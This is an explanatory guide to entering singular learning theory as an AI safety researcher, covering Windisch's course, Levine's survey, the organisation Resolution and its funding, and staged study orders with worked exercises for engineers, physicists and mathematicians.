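Daniel Windisch's course at KU Leuven is the most complete university course on the theory, with 13 one-hour sessions between February and May 2026. After an overview and a session on Bayesian statistics, the syllabus has three sessions on geometry, one of them on resolution. The sixth session presents the free energy formula, and two more cover its proof. The tenth is on neural networks. The last three return to computing thresholds, and students learn only in the final week whether they can construct a resolution for a particular model. The syllabus has no session on sampling.

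Levine's survey of September 2026 takes a mathematician in the opposite direction. It opens with the safety question of which solution training finds, then defines λ by volume, states the free energy theorem and describes the sampler, all in a few pages and with one sentence on resolution of singularities. It then turns to open problems, which Levine says a mathematician with no experience in AI safety can attempt. He advises readers to pick a problem in a language they already know and reduce it to the simplest interesting case.

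The survey is mainly meant to recruit, and it also suggests next steps. Levine recommends the ARENA curriculum for engineering and the Iliad Intensive for theory. The Intensive is a month-long, full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. The MATS and SPAR programmes pair newcomers with mentors for a first project.

His larger online collection began with problems that a language model drafted, about 200 pages in one night, and that passed an audit by a second model. Such an audit can miss a badly chosen definition, so a newcomer should first check that a problem is well posed.

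For a mathematician with a few weeks to spend, Levine's survey is the better way to find out whether the subject is interesting, while Windisch's course is better for learning to prove things in it. There seems to be demand for both. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, which ran for six weeks in late 2025, was motivated by the observation that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". Yet its introductory talk on the real log canonical threshold came only three days before the end.

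There are also shorter introductions. In *Singular learning theory and machine learning*, Pepin Lehalleur (2025) advertised a two-hour session at King's College London that approaches the local learning coefficient from Bayesian model selection, singularity theory, information theory and statistical physics. Furman gave an online introduction for mathematicians at KTH in Stockholm the same month. The weekly *Singular Learning Theory Seminar* mixes introductory lectures with research updates for students, faculty and people from industry.

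### Resolution, and who trains beginners

In 2026 many of the people who had built this teaching moved to a new organisation, Resolution, which was first called Sequent. Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute founded it. Its main figures are Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, and Murfet, who had left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Hoogland and van Wingerden are also founders. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

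Funding for the subject has reached a new scale. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant covers singular learning theory and other research areas, including game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

The change may make things harder for beginners. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that they may unintentionally reduce opportunities for this group, and they are talking to organisations that focus on training. Timaeus had described online seminars, a public chat server and academic outreach as part of its work. Someone entering the subject now should probably look for a first mentor at a university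 or through MATS or SPAR, and treat Resolution as a later employer.

### A study order for an ML engineer

Frontier language models can now do much of this algebra, and Resolution's plans depend on that. But its founders warn that some of the models' mistakes are very hard to catch, so every test in these three study orders has an answer that the reader can check.

An engineer should begin with Carroll's overview and first two main posts, then do the first few of Furman's exercises. The test is to find λ and $m$ for

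$$K=a^4+b^2c^2$$

with a uniform prior on the cube $[-1,1]^3$. Exponents add for sums, so λ = ¼ + ½ = ¾, and the logarithm from the product survives, so $m=2$. Then check the answer by drawing random points. About 0.50% of them have $K\le10^{-4}$ and about 0.022% have $K\le10^{-6}$, which gives a slope of 0.68. The engineer is ready to move on when they can explain why the slope isn't 0.75.

The notebooks, the paper by Lau and colleagues, and the comparison by Hitchcock and Hoogland come next. One test is a linear network with two 4×4 matrices $A$ and $B$, where the true product is the diagonal matrix $D$ with entries 1, 1, 0, 0 and the labels have ordinary noise. If $A$ is the identity and $B=D$, moving the weights can change all 16 entries of the product to first order, so the local learning coefficient is 8. If $A=B=D$, only 12 entries can change to first order, which contributes 6. The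 remaining 2×2 product, whose true value is zero, contributes 3/2, for a total of 7.5.

The engineer's estimates should stay within 10% of both values over a tenfold range of step sizes, and should not change when the chain runs several times longer. A sampler that passes this test may still rank the two solutions in the wrong order, since they differ by only 6%. Anyone who plans to rank models should see this error once on a model where they know the correct order.

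The last stage is reading the results papers critically. Suppose two checkpoints give learning coefficient estimates of 120 and 90 with a million data points. Since $n\beta$ is about 72,400, an error of about 0.0004 in the baseline loss would explain the whole gap. An engineer who checks for this before writing about a phase transition is ready to start on their own models.

### A study order for a physicist

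Physicists can skip most of the introductory posts. They should start with the dictionary between posteriors and Gibbs distributions, and with Watanabe's 2024 review, which he wrote for physicists. As a test, they can use equipartition to find the heat capacity of $K=(a^3-b^4)^2$. The answer is 7/24, because scaling $a$ by $t^4$ and $b$ by $t^3$ multiplies area by $t^7$ and $K$ by $t^{24}$. They should also be able to explain why the same method gives 1 for $(a-b)^2$, when the correct value is ½, because this shows them when the method fails.

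The second stage is the randomness of the data, from chapters 4 and 5 of the green book. The test is to take a normal model with mean $w^3$ and true mean zero, and to repeat the two integrations by parts that gave the prediction error for mean $w^2$. With $s=n^{1/6}w$ and $M=\langle s^3\rangle$, the first one gives

$$\langle s^6\rangle=\tfrac13+\xi M,$$

and the second leads to $\mathbb E[M^2]=\frac13$. The expected error is half of that over $n$, which is $\frac1{6n}$, as it should be for λ = 1/6.

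Only then does a physicist need algebra, and Lin's thesis is the place to get it. Try

$$K=(a+b)^2+a^2b^2 .$$

Since $ab=b(a+b)-b^2$, the functions $a+b$ and $ab$ generate the same ideal as $a+b$ and $b^2$. So $K$ is comparable to $c^2+b^4$ with $c=a+b$, and λ = ¾. Two shortcuts give incorrect values: reading λ off the Newton polygon in the coordinates $(a,b)$ would give 1, and a physicist who expands to second order sees one flat direction and may guess ½.

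### A study order for a mathematician

A mathematician usually lacks the statistics, and going straight to the grey book's geometry puts off learning it. It is better to read Levine's few pages on the theory and then the first four chapters of the green book. The test needs only a coin. Suppose it lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the prior for its bias is uniform. The marginal likelihood of the sequence is

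$$\int_0^1 w^{50}(1-w)^{50}\,dw=\frac1{101\binom{100}{50}} .$$

The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is 71.40, which exceeds the loss of the best-fitting bias by 2.08. The theory's leading term for this excess, $\frac12\log n$, is 2.30. The reader should be able to derive the difference between 2.30 and 2.08 from the Fisher information, which is 4, and the factor of $2\pi$ in the Gaussian integral.

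The geometry comes second, from Lin's thesis, Windisch's lecture notes and chapters 2 to 6 of the grey book. Before going on, the mathematician should be able to resolve $K=(a^2-b^5)^2$ by blowing up points and record the powers of $K$ and of the Jacobian on every divisor. The smallest ratio should come from a divisor where these powers are 20 and 6, which gives λ = (6+1)/20 = 7/20. The mathematician should also be able to say which step of the proof fails when the true distribution lies outside the model.

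The third stage is to run the sampler on one small network, using ARENA to learn any missing programming skills, and then choose a problem. One of Levine's problems, which suits an algebraist particularly well, concerns networks that learn to add modulo an odd number $p$. Each hidden neuron looks up one number for each input, squares the sum of the two numbers and writes a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. Some exact solutions use a single Fourier frequency per neuron, which makes them easy to understand. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the smallest local learning coefficient has this form. A proof would link a small coefficient to an understandable mechanism, at least in this model. A counterexample would show that the smallest coefficient doesn't guarantee this form.

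The first interesting case has $p=5$, nine neurons and therefore 135 parameters. A mathematician is ready to attempt it when they can write down one exact Fourier solution, compute the rank $r$ of the Hessian there and deduce that the local learning coefficient lies between $\frac r2$ and $\frac r2+\frac{135-r}4$.
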